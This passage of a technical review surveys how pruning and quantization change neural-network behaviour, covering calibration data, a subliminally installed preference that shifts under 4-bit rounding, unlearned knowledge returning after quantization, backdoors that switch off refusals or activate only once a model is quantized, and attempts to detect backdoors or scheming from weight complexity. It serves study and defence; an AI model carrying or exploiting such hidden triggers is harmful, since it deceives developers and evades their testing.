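Early evidence of uneven damage came from magnitude pruning of image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. For each dataset and pruning level, they trained 30 networks from random weights, gradually removing 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights during training. They also quantized networks after training, to 16 bits and to 8 bits by two methods.

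They compared compressed and uncompressed networks by class and by image. For each class, such as a breed of dog, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy, at the 5% significance level. For each image, they compared the most common label among the 30 compressed networks with the most common label among the 30 uncompressed ones. If the labels differed, they counted the image as affected, whether or not either label was right. The table gives their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 50,000 test images.

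| Compression | Accuracy | Classes that shifted | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Chance accounts for some of these counts. A thousand tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 significant classes even if compression did nothing, so the results for 30% pruning and 16-bit weights barely exceed what chance would produce. Rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet about 2,000 images were still counted as affected, probably because of random differences between separately trained sets of networks. Subtracting these leaves about 1,000 images attributable to pruning at 70% and about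 3,000 at 90%.

Removing 70% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but 372 classes shifted relative to that average change. Some did better and others worse, and the losses were much larger than the gains.

Quantization seems better than pruning for reaching a given network size, but it isn't clear that it shifts fewer classes for a given loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization does less uneven damage, comparing the 119 classes that shifted under 8-bit fixed-point weights with the 637 at 90% pruning. But those two sets of networks differ by almost four points of accuracy. The 30% pruned networks have the same accuracy as the 8-bit fixed-point ones, and fewer of their classes shifted. The conclusion holds up better for networks of the same size. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of the original 32-bit weight, and pruning has to remove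 at least 75% of the weights to save as much space.

To find out what the affected images had in common, the researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet pictures without telling them which were affected.

| Description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 59% | 40% |
| Object easily confused with another class | 44% | 9% |
| Label wrong or impossible to tell | 20% | 9% |
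| Blurred, framed or otherwise corrupted | 14% | 14% |
| Cartoon, painting or sculpture | 6% | 3% |

Many affected images therefore had no clear right answer, and an uncompressed network got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues say the damage falls on the "long tail" of unusual cases. Their CelebA results support this, since affected images more often had uncommon attributes. The ImageNet survey mainly shows that pruning changes the network's answers on ambiguous images, which are not necessarily rare.

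Pruning lowered accuracy more on inputs from outside the usual distribution. On ordinary test images, 90% pruning lowered accuracy by about 5% of its original value. On images with added shot noise, a grainy kind of interference, the pruned networks' accuracy was 40% below that of unpruned networks on the same images. On images with changed brightness, it was 8% below. All these figures compare groups of separately trained networks, so they show how pruning tends to affect accuracy, not how it changed any one network.

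### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two models with the same accuracy may answer different questions correctly. If both have an accuracy of α, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to α. At 60% accuracy, the range is 20% to 60%. *Churn* is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right:

churn = accuracy of the original + accuracy of the copy − 2 × share that both get right.

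In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap between each of four language models and copies of it with 8 to 2 bits per weight. Their most striking case is Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, a test of working out which of two things a sentence refers to. The original and the 6-bit copy both scored 52%, but they were both right on only 29.4% of the questions. The churn, the share of questions that only one of them got right, is therefore 45.2%.

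A score of 52% on a test with two options is close to guessing, however, and two unrelated guessers with that score would both be right on 27% of the questions. When a model is this unsure, a tiny error can change its answer. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) state in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* that the top option stays the same if no option's score changes by as much as half the gap between the top two. The closer that gap is to zero, the smaller the error that may change the answer.

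The original models also appear to have been scored by a different procedure from the compressed copies. If so, part of the disagreement comes from the scoring rather than from compression. Damage from rounding normally grows as the number of bits falls, but in these tests most of the damage at 4 bits is already present at 8 bits. Vicuna's perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, is 7.31 for the original, 9.24 at 8 bits, 9.35 for the better of two 4-bit formats, and 11.66 at 2 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on science questions falls from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits and is 64.5% at 4 bits.

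Rababah and colleagues also report a "flip rate" of 31.8% for their best case, Mistral-7B on science questions, but this includes questions that both versions got wrong. Their figures imply a churn of 15.4%. For the same model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, churn at 6 bits was 6.1%. Equal accuracy can hide changed answers, as they argue, but their numbers are probably too high to estimate how many answers compression changes.

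### Why rounding leaves most predictions alone

Rounding every weight to 4 bits adds an error in each layer, but these errors mostly don't accumulate. Chen, Beyer and colleagues investigated the reason in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026). They rounded Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 64 layers, to a 4-bit format without calibration data. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points. The most likely next token changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text, so average accuracy didn't reflect much of the change in individual predictions.

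Something the network acquires in training must limit the error from rounding. Chen and colleagues found that rounded weights stay just as close to the originals in an untrained copy of the network with random weights, but the copy's final internal error was 5.5 times as large as the trained network's. The usual explanation for this robustness, that the rounded weights are very close to the originals, is therefore not enough.

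Each layer adds an update to the *hidden state*, a list of numbers from which the model finally predicts the next token. Let e be the error in the hidden state that a layer receives, and u the error in the update that it adds. The size of the combined error follows from

‖e + u‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖u‖² + 2e·u.

In the untrained network, e and u point in unrelated directions, so the last term is close to zero and the squared errors add up. In the trained network, u usually points partly against e, which makes the last term negative. For example, errors of size 3 and 2 at right angles combine to √13, or about 3.6. At 120°, they combine to √7, or about 2.6, which is smaller than the error of 3 that the layer received.

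This cancellation offset half of the squared error that the updates added over the first 48 layers of Qwen3-32B. When Chen and colleagues removed the cancelling part of the error in layers 17 to 48, the relative error at the end was 2.9 times as large, which is good evidence that the cancellation is a cause of the robustness. Nearly all of the cancellation came from the way layers respond to errors in their inputs, and almost none from the rounding of their own weights.

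The hidden state that reached the output still pointed about 12.5° away from the original, which sounds like a lot. The model computes the score of token k as the dot product of the hidden state h with that token's own vector wₖ:

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ,

where θₖ is the angle between the two. The hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a rotation in a random direction is almost entirely at right angles to any given wₖ. On average, θₖ changed by just 0.16°.

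Tokens with high scores tend to have smaller angles, which further reduces the relative effect of a change in angle on their scores. A small change δ in the angle θₖ, in radians, alters the score by a fraction of about δ tan θₖ. A change of 0.16° alters the score by about 0.5% if θₖ is 60° and by 3.2% if it is 85°.

Relative changes in score are only part of the explanation, because probabilities depend on absolute ones, and in this example those are nearly equal for vectors of the same length. The rest comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Writing Δ for the change that rounding causes, and p and p̂ for the original and rounded model's probabilities, Chen and colleagues give the identity

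Δ log pₖ = Δzₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ Δzⱼ − KL(p‖p̂).

If token k has a probability of 0.9, nine tenths of the change in its score also appears in the sum and cancels, but at a probability of 0.001 almost none of it does. In three examples from different texts, the relative change in probability was 2.5 to 4.4 times as large for the tokens ranked 29th and 30th as for the top five.

The KL divergence weights each token by its original probability, so it stays small when the leading tokens are stable. This part of the mechanism protects confident outputs, whether the input is common or rare. It would therefore help to preserve a model's confident response to a password, since that response also has a high-ranked token.

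It is less certain whether the cancellation between layers also works on unusual inputs. Chen and colleagues measured it on web text, encyclopedia articles and maths problems, and even there it failed at about 0.28% of positions, or about 1.4 in a 500-token text. They left these positions out of their averages and examined them separately. The large errors there sometimes, but not always, led to wrong outputs. The analysis also covers one prediction at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when a changed token becomes part of the text the model reads next.

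### How much does the choice of calibration data matter?

The two-weight example suggests that the choice of calibration data should matter a great deal, but engineers long assumed it made little difference. Williams and Aletras tested this assumption with four compression methods and nine models. They drew ten calibration samples from each of five sources of text and ran 11 standard tests on each of the 1,800 resulting compressed models.

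Their largest effects came from pruning. When they pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT, calibrating on ten different samples from the same collection of web text gave accuracies from 52.7% to 61.7% on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the range was 66.4% to 73.0%. The source of the text also mattered, with Vicuna-7B averaging 56.3% across tasks when calibrated on one collection of web text and 52.7% when calibrated on news articles. For SpQR, a quantization method that keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision, the best and worst sources usually differed by only about 0.2 points.

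Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion for newer models. They quantized six models using calibration samples ranging from good web text to random punctuation marks, and using the same sentences in many languages. OPT 6.7B, an older Meta model used in much of the research on quantization, did much worse when the samples were punctuation or were in most languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B hardly changed.

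Paglieri and colleagues trace the difference to *outliers*, a few internal values far larger than the rest. Outliers widen the range that a fixed number of levels has to cover, which makes the steps between levels coarser. Of the six models, OPT had the largest outliers, and they varied with the language of the text. The newer models' outliers were smaller and more consistent, so a compression method gets much the same information from almost any text. They attribute this to changes in how developers train models.

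Separating pruning from quantization resolves most of the disagreement. Paglieri and colleagues tested only quantization, where Williams and Aletras had also found small differences between sources of calibration data. Rounding keeps an approximation of every weight, including the weight of 5 in the example, which pruning removes. Chen and colleagues succeeded without calibration data, which also fits the view that newer models tolerate 4-bit rounding well.

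But both studies relied on perplexity and short tests, mainly of common sense. Neither tested whether the models could still write code or solve maths problems.

### What is lost when the data omit it

Xu and colleagues tested these abilities directly. They used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, varying only the calibration data between runs, and divided each score by the original model's. "General" covers predicting the last word of a passage and answering trivia questions. The last row is an equal mix of general text, common sense, code and maths.

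| Calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Wikipedia | 56.4% | 82.0% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| Maths problems (MetaMath) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Mixture weighted towards code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

The choice of calibration data had little effect on common sense, so testing only common sense would not reveal its effect on other abilities. The model calibrated on web text could no longer write working programs. Calibrating on maths problems preserved much of the maths ability, but less general knowledge survived. The equal mixture was the best overall, but it still lost almost half of the coding ability and preserved less of the maths than maths data alone.

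An average over all four areas can hide the same trade-off. With Wanda, four single-source samples gave overall scores between 34.0% and 34.9%, but the share of coding ability they preserved ranged from 1.3% to 8.4%. The overall scores stayed close because the samples that preserved more coding ability preserved less general ability.

Removing 60% of the weights is drastic, and the choice of calibration data mattered less at 30%. There, the model calibrated on web text kept 93.3% of its overall performance and the one calibrated on the equal mixture kept 97.9%. That gap of 4.6 points grew to 18.8 at 60%. SparseGPT was also more sensitive to the calibration data than Wanda, whose overall scores varied by only 4.4 points at 60%. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because SparseGPT uses the data both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust those that remain. Their ranking of the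 main calibration sets also held on tests that they had not used to design the mixtures.

For quantization, the evidence is less consistent. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using calibration data on different subjects. When they quantized Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ, replacing Wikipedia text with maths questions raised maths accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4% and lowered code accuracy from 34.0% to 32.4%. Replacing the Wikipedia text with code questions raised code accuracy to 42.9% and lowered maths accuracy to 32.6%. Across both models and two quantization methods, maths data raised maths accuracy by 5.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and code data raised code accuracy by 4.4 to 8.8 points.

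These results conflict with those of Paglieri and colleagues, and the different tests only partly explain the conflict. In the study by He and colleagues, calibrating on common-sense questions also raised scores on common-sense tests by 3.5 to 6.4 points. Paglieri and colleagues found no significant gain on two such tests, even when they calibrated on the tests' own questions and answers.

One result from He and colleagues is a reason to distrust the exact sizes of the effects they report. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.7% on code when they calibrated GPTQ on 16 passages, but 34.0% when they used 128. That drop of almost 24 points is far larger than the gain from any change in the text's subject. Their findings agree in direction with the mechanism, but how much the subject matters for 4-bit quantization remains unsettled.

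### Choosing data for rare words and close decisions

Other researchers select calibration data for a property that cuts across subjects. In *Frequency Matters*, Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) aim for rare words. Their procedure repeatedly adds the passage with the most words not yet in the sample. On Llama-3.1-8B, it beat random sampling in 24 of 33 comparisons, but the average gains were small. With GPTQ, the mean score over 11 tests rose from 59.3% to 60.2%.

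About three quarters of that gain came from one test, ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy there rose from 46.5% to 53.9%, compared with 58.4% for the original. The other ten tests gained 0.2 points on average. We would expect small gains from the two-weight example, because including a rare word once or twice adds only a tiny amount to the average error. A method that minimises that average will still sacrifice the word's weights unless they were already almost worth keeping.

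Yang and colleagues want to preserve a model's confidence. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 may give them 0.95 and 0.05 after quantization. Its answer and accuracy are the same, but a system that sends uncertain cases to a person would no longer send this one.

To prevent such changes, they choose calibration questions on which the original model is nearly undecided. Their main test is SQuAD 2.0, in which the model has to recognise which questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. With Wikipedia text as calibration data, 4-bit copies of eight models agreed with the originals on 74.5% of the decisions about whether a question was answerable. When the calibration data was three quarters close decisions and one quarter generic material, agreement rose to 85.0%, and their measure of the change in accuracy on these decisions relative to the originals fell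 from 0.455 to 0.213.

The same sample did worse than several others on six ordinary question-answering tests, where agreement was 81.8%. A 4-bit method that uses no calibration data reached 86.4% there. Yang and colleagues offer a short argument for why one mixture may not suit every use. Let r be the share of close decisions in the calibration data and θ their share in the inputs that matter after release. If a loss always lies between 0 and 1, and close decisions don't overlap with the generic material, then

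|average loss in use − average loss on the calibration mixture| ≤ |θ − r|.

Setting r equal to θ makes this limit zero, but no single r can do so for two uses with different values of θ. Because the inequality gives only an upper limit, a mixture with the wrong r won't necessarily do badly. A sample of only close decisions did worse than the three-quarters mixture even on SQuAD 2.0.

Most of these researchers first specified an ability and then selected data to protect it. Monaco and colleagues did not need to do this, but their gains were small. Xu and colleagues left safety-related behaviour to future work, so their results don't show how compression affects refusals or preferences that a model does not normally express.

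## Can compression bring out or remove behaviour that tests of the original missed?

A test can miss a deployed model's behaviour because it leaves out the kind of input that produces the behaviour (a *coverage failure*) or because people test one function and deploy another (a *version failure*). Testing the pruned row of four weights only on the common input A is a coverage failure, because it won't reveal that the row ignores B. Testing the original row on both A and B and then deploying the pruned row is a version failure. The test covers every input and the original row gives the right output each time, but the result for B doesn't apply to the pruned row.

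Testing more prompts can fix a coverage failure, but it can't fix a version failure if all the prompts go to the original model. Fixing a version failure requires running the prompts on the compressed copy and using a statistical test of equivalence to separate real differences from noise.

### A preference that depends on the rounding method

Quantization can cause a version failure even on everyday prompts. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) gave a language model a preference for pandas through *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions the trait. They measured the preference before and after quantization.

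Masud and Shefa instructed a teacher model, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer pandas and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They kept only clean lists of numbers, sampled 7,500 of them and fine-tuned two fresh copies of the model on the sample, using different random seeds. Two control models got the same training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The word "panda" appeared nowhere in the number lists.

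The test was 50 prompts that each asked for a favourite animal in one word. For every model, Masud and Shefa averaged the probability of the answer "panda" over the prompts. Rounding can shift this probability in any model, so they subtracted the controls' average at the same precision. They then calculated the *net strength* of the preference as

R = (P_student − P_controls after rounding) / (P_student − P_controls at 16 bits).

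A value of 1 means that rounding left the preference unchanged. The comparison covers two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, neither of which uses calibration data. Both rounded the same layers in groups of 64 weights, and the overall size of their errors differed by only about 4%. The table gives results for both seeds and includes models that learned the preference from text that openly mentioned pandas.

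| Precision | Controls | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text | Net strength, numbers | Net strength, panda text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| HQQ, 8 bits | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% | 1.10, 1.03 | 1.03, 1.03 |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% | 1.23, 1.30 | 0.99, 1.02 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.04, 0.98 |

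A test at 16 bits would have found this preference, but would have overestimated its strength in a deployed 4-bit copy made with one method and underestimated it in a copy made with the other. The two 4-bit copies take up about the same number of bits and have weight errors of about the same size, yet the preference is more than four times as strong in one as in the other. Little changed at 8 bits. At 3 bits, rounding the transformer layers disrupted the unmodified model's answers, and at 2 bits the models no longer produced words, so 4 bits was the only setting where the models still worked and the preference changed a lot.

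When HQQ also rounded the output layer, its errors gave net strengths of 1.33 and 1.40. Masud and Shefa then shuffled these errors at random within each group of 64 weights to test whether their arrangement mattered. Across four shuffles, the net strength ranged from 0.22 to 1.58. Reversing the sign of every error gave 0.90.

Shuffling the errors among the weights can change the output because a layer multiplies each weight's error by the matching input. Suppose two weights have errors of 0.03 and −0.01 and their inputs are 1 and 3. The effects cancel, since 0.03 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0. If the errors swap places, the output is off by −0.01 × 1 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.08. A limit on the size of the weight errors therefore doesn't determine what happens to any particular behaviour.

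In the two most extreme shuffles, the controls stayed within two percentage points of their 16-bit average, so the change was specific to the installed preference. In the other two shuffles, the controls fell from 17% to 10–11%, so rounding errors can also change preferences that nobody installed.

Net strength varied less across the quantization methods in the models trained on panda text (0.98 to 1.19) than in those trained on numbers (0.27 to 1.40). The contrast was smaller under the rearranged errors, with ranges of 0.64 to 1.19 and 0.22 to 1.58. Subliminal learning may not be the cause of this difference. The panda text worked so quickly that Masud and Shefa stopped after nine training steps to match the other models' preference. Training on numbers took 342 steps and changed the weights more, and they acknowledge that the larger weight changes could explain the difference.

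The experiment covers one model, one harmless trait and two seeds, and it measures only the first word of each answer. It shows that a behaviour can be stronger or weaker at 4 bits than in a 16-bit test, but not how often this happens or whether harmful behaviour changes in the same way. Nobody designed these models to react to rounding, but Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can deliberately build models that look harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantized.

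### Forgetting that rounding undid

Earlier evidence of version failures came from *unlearning*, training a model to lose specified knowledge, such as private details or a copyrighted book. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods also penalised damage to other knowledge. Models trained with those four retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Results at 8 bits were close to those at full precision.

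In one case, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to continue passages from Harry Potter after unlearning, and scored the overlap with the real text out of 100. The model scored 13.0 at full precision and 75.6 at 4 bits, while a model trained without the novels scored 13.6 at 4 bits. Rounding also restored knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. On questions the model should still have been able to answer, its score rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the 50.5 scored by a 4-bit copy of the original. In this case, the rounded model behaved much as if the unlearning had never happened. On the news articles, two 4-bit methods that use calibration data gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

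They argue that the changes to the weights are too small to survive rounding. Unlearning methods usually train with small steps to protect other knowledge, so each weight hardly moves. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1, as in the row of four weights, and unlearning changes −0.32 to −0.33. Both values round to −0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 0.01 carries only one weight in ten across a boundary. At 8 bits the step is 16 times smaller, about 0.006, so the same change moves every weight to a new value. *QUAIL* (2026) makes the same argument.

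This explanation is incomplete, though. The one weight in ten that crosses a boundary moves by a full 0.1, so the average change is still 0.01. Rounding concentrates the update in fewer weights and makes it noisier, but doesn't cancel it on average. For the panda preference, Masud and Shefa found that more than 99% of the weight change survived along its original direction under both 4-bit methods, even though one of them, NF4, removed about 70% of the preference.

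Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Forgetting That Sticks*. They found that the updates from existing unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the 4-bit rounding step. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge before unlearning by *gradient ascent*, which trains in reverse so that the targeted text becomes less likely. It scored 26% after unlearning and 31% once rounded to 4 bits. If rounding simply erased such small updates, the model should have regained almost all of its lost accuracy. Across their main comparisons, rounding changed the accuracy of models unlearned with existing methods by between −3 and +13 percentage points.

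A rival explanation is that forgetting is fragile, so that even a small disturbance of the weights can undo it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, approximate the effect of a rounding error e on the loss as

change in loss ≈ gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe,

where g is the slope of the loss at the unlearned weights and H describes its curvature. Around one unlearned model, they found that the loss on the forgotten articles changed much more sharply than the loss on the retained ones. Their plot covers only two random directions out of billions, so it is weak evidence alone. But it fits the panda result better than the idea of lost updates does, because noise can alter behaviour while the update itself survives.

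### Forgetting that survives rounding

Wang and colleagues' remedy simulates rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only the layers most responsible for the targeted knowledge. It would help under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which is correct. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces another method, MASC, whose forgetting mostly survives rounding to 4 bits. The table compares both methods with gradient ascent on the BBC articles. "Verbatim" measures how much a model's continuation of an article overlaps with the real text, and "knowledge" measures how much its answers to questions about the articles overlap with the right answers.

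| Model | Verbatim, full precision | Verbatim, 4 bits | Knowledge, full precision | Knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | 14.1 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| The same with the remedy (Wang and colleagues) | – | 22.2 | – | 33.0 |
| MASC | 1.1 | 5.8 | 19.4 | 28.8 |

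These methods should be judged against a model that never saw the articles, since even that model can guess some answers. By that standard, both newer methods did well at 4 bits. MASC's scores rose by about 5 and 9 points after rounding but stayed below those of the model trained without the articles. The remedy from Wang and colleagues also left the knowledge score below that model's, though verbatim overlap was slightly higher. However, it lowered the score on knowledge the model should have kept, at 38.9 compared with 46.5. In *KUDA* (2026), forgetting also held at 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some of its other abilities at 4 bits.

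Sadhu and colleagues address the problem of small updates more directly. Their method finds the part of the network that matters most for the targeted knowledge, about 3% of the weights, and enlarges each change there to at least one rounding step. On the biology test, accuracy was 43% after unlearning and 39% after rounding, and the score on a general knowledge test fell by only three points. Without the enlargement, forgetting was weaker, but rounding still did not reverse it.

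Another approach trains *low-rank adapters*, small matrices added to a frozen model that can later be merged into its weights. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, merged the adapters before rounding and found that forgetting changed little at 4 bits. However, their experiments showed no large rebound with ordinary fine-tuning either. One method removed all verbatim recall of Harry Potter, and none of it returned at 4 bits, whereas recall rose from 0 to 17.9 with the same kind of method in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Some of the other models had unlearned so little that there was little to recover.

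A method that stops removed facts from returning after compression can also erase the facts a model should keep. Khan and Sohel (*DurableUn*, 2026) taught a model facts about fictitious authors, then used adapters to remove some of them. When they removed the facts with gradient ascent, rounding the adapters to 4 bits raised accuracy on those facts from 2.8% to 26.2%. Their own method kept it at about 4%, but accuracy on the facts the model should have kept was also just 4.5%, compared with 52% for gradient ascent. They saw no rebound when they merged the adapters into the model before rounding with NF4. Their 8-bit results are hard to trust because every method scored exactly zero on the removed facts, including four that had hardly forgotten anything at full precision.

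The rebound that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore real, but its rate varies with the unlearning method, how far training goes and which weights the engineer rounds, so the 83% figure does not apply generally.

### Compression as a way to remove behaviour

Compression on ordinary data can damage abilities that the data don't exercise, so some researchers have proposed using it to remove unwanted behaviour. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced *fine-pruning* as a defence against *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger. The defender runs the network on trusted data, prunes the neurons that stay mostly inactive, and then trains the remaining ones on trusted data. In 2023, Stephen Casper argued more broadly for "safely scoped" language models, which keep only the abilities their intended use requires, and included compression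 among the possible ways to make them.

The two-weight example shows why this might work, since pruning on ordinary data removed the weight that rarely mattered. If that weight produces hidden behaviour in response to a trigger, pruning removes the behaviour too. The method fails if the behaviour depends on weights that also matter for ordinary inputs. Quantization is less promising than pruning because it keeps an approximate version of every weight.

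Pruning experiments by Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that compression can remove whole abilities. When they calibrated the pruning on web text, the model kept most of its common sense but almost none of its coding ability. It also lost more than a third of its general performance, so this is an imprecise way to narrow a model's abilities.

Hidden behaviour can depend on very few neurons. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) pruned about 0.1% of the neurons in six open models. This reduced the success rate of the backdoors by more than 95% and preserved 97% of ordinary performance on average. To choose the neurons, they searched for inputs that acted like triggers and identified the neurons most closely tied to the response, rather than looking for neurons that were inactive on trusted data. They also found that harmful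 requests with a trigger produced internal activity resembling that of harmless requests. Ordinary data may therefore activate the relevant neurons too, in which case fine-pruning would leave them in place.

Pruning without knowledge of the trigger has had mixed results. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares six ways to prune *attention heads*. One worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, but two others worked better against triggers based on writing style, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to choose.

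Other experiments count more clearly against compression as a defence. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested existing defences, including pruning and 4-bit rounding, on models with backdoors that switched off refusals. The defences often failed to both suppress the hidden behaviour and keep the model useful. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), fine-pruning on clean samples didn't reduce a backdoor's success rate, though it lowered ordinary performance on one task by 3.2%.

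Iwahana and colleagues had more success by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakened the unknown backdoor, probably because the two backdoors changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. The defender still had to know what kind of behaviour the unknown backdoor produced, such as answering harmful requests. In all these experiments, the researchers could check whether the behaviour was gone because they knew the real trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can confirm only that the pruned model still does well on ordinary inputs, which is also true of a model with a working backdoor.

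## Does complexity measured on ordinary inputs reveal behaviour on unusual ones?

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't test for it directly, but might be able to detect the backdoor from its effects on the weights. A network uses the same weights for many behaviours. If some of those weights also produce extra behaviour on unseen inputs, the network may tolerate less change to its weights before its ordinary outputs change. Its description length, measured only on ordinary inputs, would then be longer than that of a network without the extra behaviour.

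The average-case length can't reveal behaviour on unusual inputs, because it is the same for any two networks that give the same outputs on every input that can occur under P. Measures such as local volume might reveal it. Local volume counts only the acceptable weights that can be reached from the trained network in a straight line without passing through unacceptable ones. It depends on how a network computes its outputs, so it can differ between two networks whose ordinary outputs are identical.

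Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, outputs a on a rare input and a × b on ordinary inputs, and its ordinary output must stay within 0.01 of zero. A clean network has a = 0 and b = 0. A network with hidden behaviour has a = 5 and b = 0, so it outputs 5 on the rare input, and b suppresses that response on ordinary inputs. When a is fixed at 0, b can take any value, but when a is fixed at 5, b must stay within 0.002 of zero. If b can range from −1 to 1, specifying it that precisely takes about 9 bits, which can be measured without the rare input. But if the hidden response came from a separate weight that ordinary inputs always multiply by zero, it would add nothing to the description length measured on those inputs, like the weights from unlit pixels.

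### A network trained to fail on held-out images

An experiment by Scherlis and Belrose provides the best evidence that complexity measured on ordinary inputs can reveal behaviour on unusual ones. They trained two versions of a ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. For one version, they added a term to the training objective that encouraged poor performance on a held-out "poison" set. This network still fit its ordinary training images but did worse than the normal one on new images.

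They then estimated both local volumes on 1,024 ordinary test images, with a tolerance of 0.01 nats. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, and therefore the longer description, even though the measurement used no poison images. The same was true when they used clean training images, which is more impressive because the two networks behaved indistinguishably on those images.

Earlier in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. This lasted until about 30,000 steps, which is also when the loss on the test images and the loss on the poison set diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the added objective at first limited how much the network learned, so it was simpler. Later it overfit, and its volume fell below the normal network's.

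They conclude that local volume can detect poor generalization, or excess complexity, from data on which a model looks normal. They only hope that such estimates will eventually help to detect backdoors and *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims from its developers.

### From a damaged network to a narrow trigger

The poisoning was much easier to detect than a backdoor, which, if well made, doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary new images. The poisoning lowered that accuracy, so a developer could have found the problem by checking accuracy on a fresh test set.

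Scherlis and Belrose also had a normal network to compare with. Volume tends to fall during training, so a small volume might indicate hidden behaviour or just longer training. Before 30,000 steps, even comparing the two networks would have singled out the wrong one. A developer with one finished model has no normal network to compare it with, and training one would require data they know is free of the backdoor.

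A narrow trigger may also add too little description length to measure. A single-pattern exception can take only a few dozen bits to describe, and even 100 bits would be one part in 12 million of the 1.2 billion bits estimated for Pythia 31M. The error in that estimate is unknown, but Scherlis and Belrose say the unadjusted method typically understates volume by millions of orders of magnitude, and each million is equivalent to 3.3 million bits. Much of the error might cancel when two similar networks are compared, but it would have to cancel almost perfectly for a 100-bit difference to show.

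However, a trained network may use far more bits than it needs to implement a rule. The parity network took 870 bits when built by hand and 2.8 million when trained. Likewise, a trigger that can be described in 100 bits might constrain thousands of weights. The small size of the rule is therefore a reason for doubt, but it isn't enough to tell us how much a backdoor changes the local volume.

### Where hidden behaviour sits in the weights

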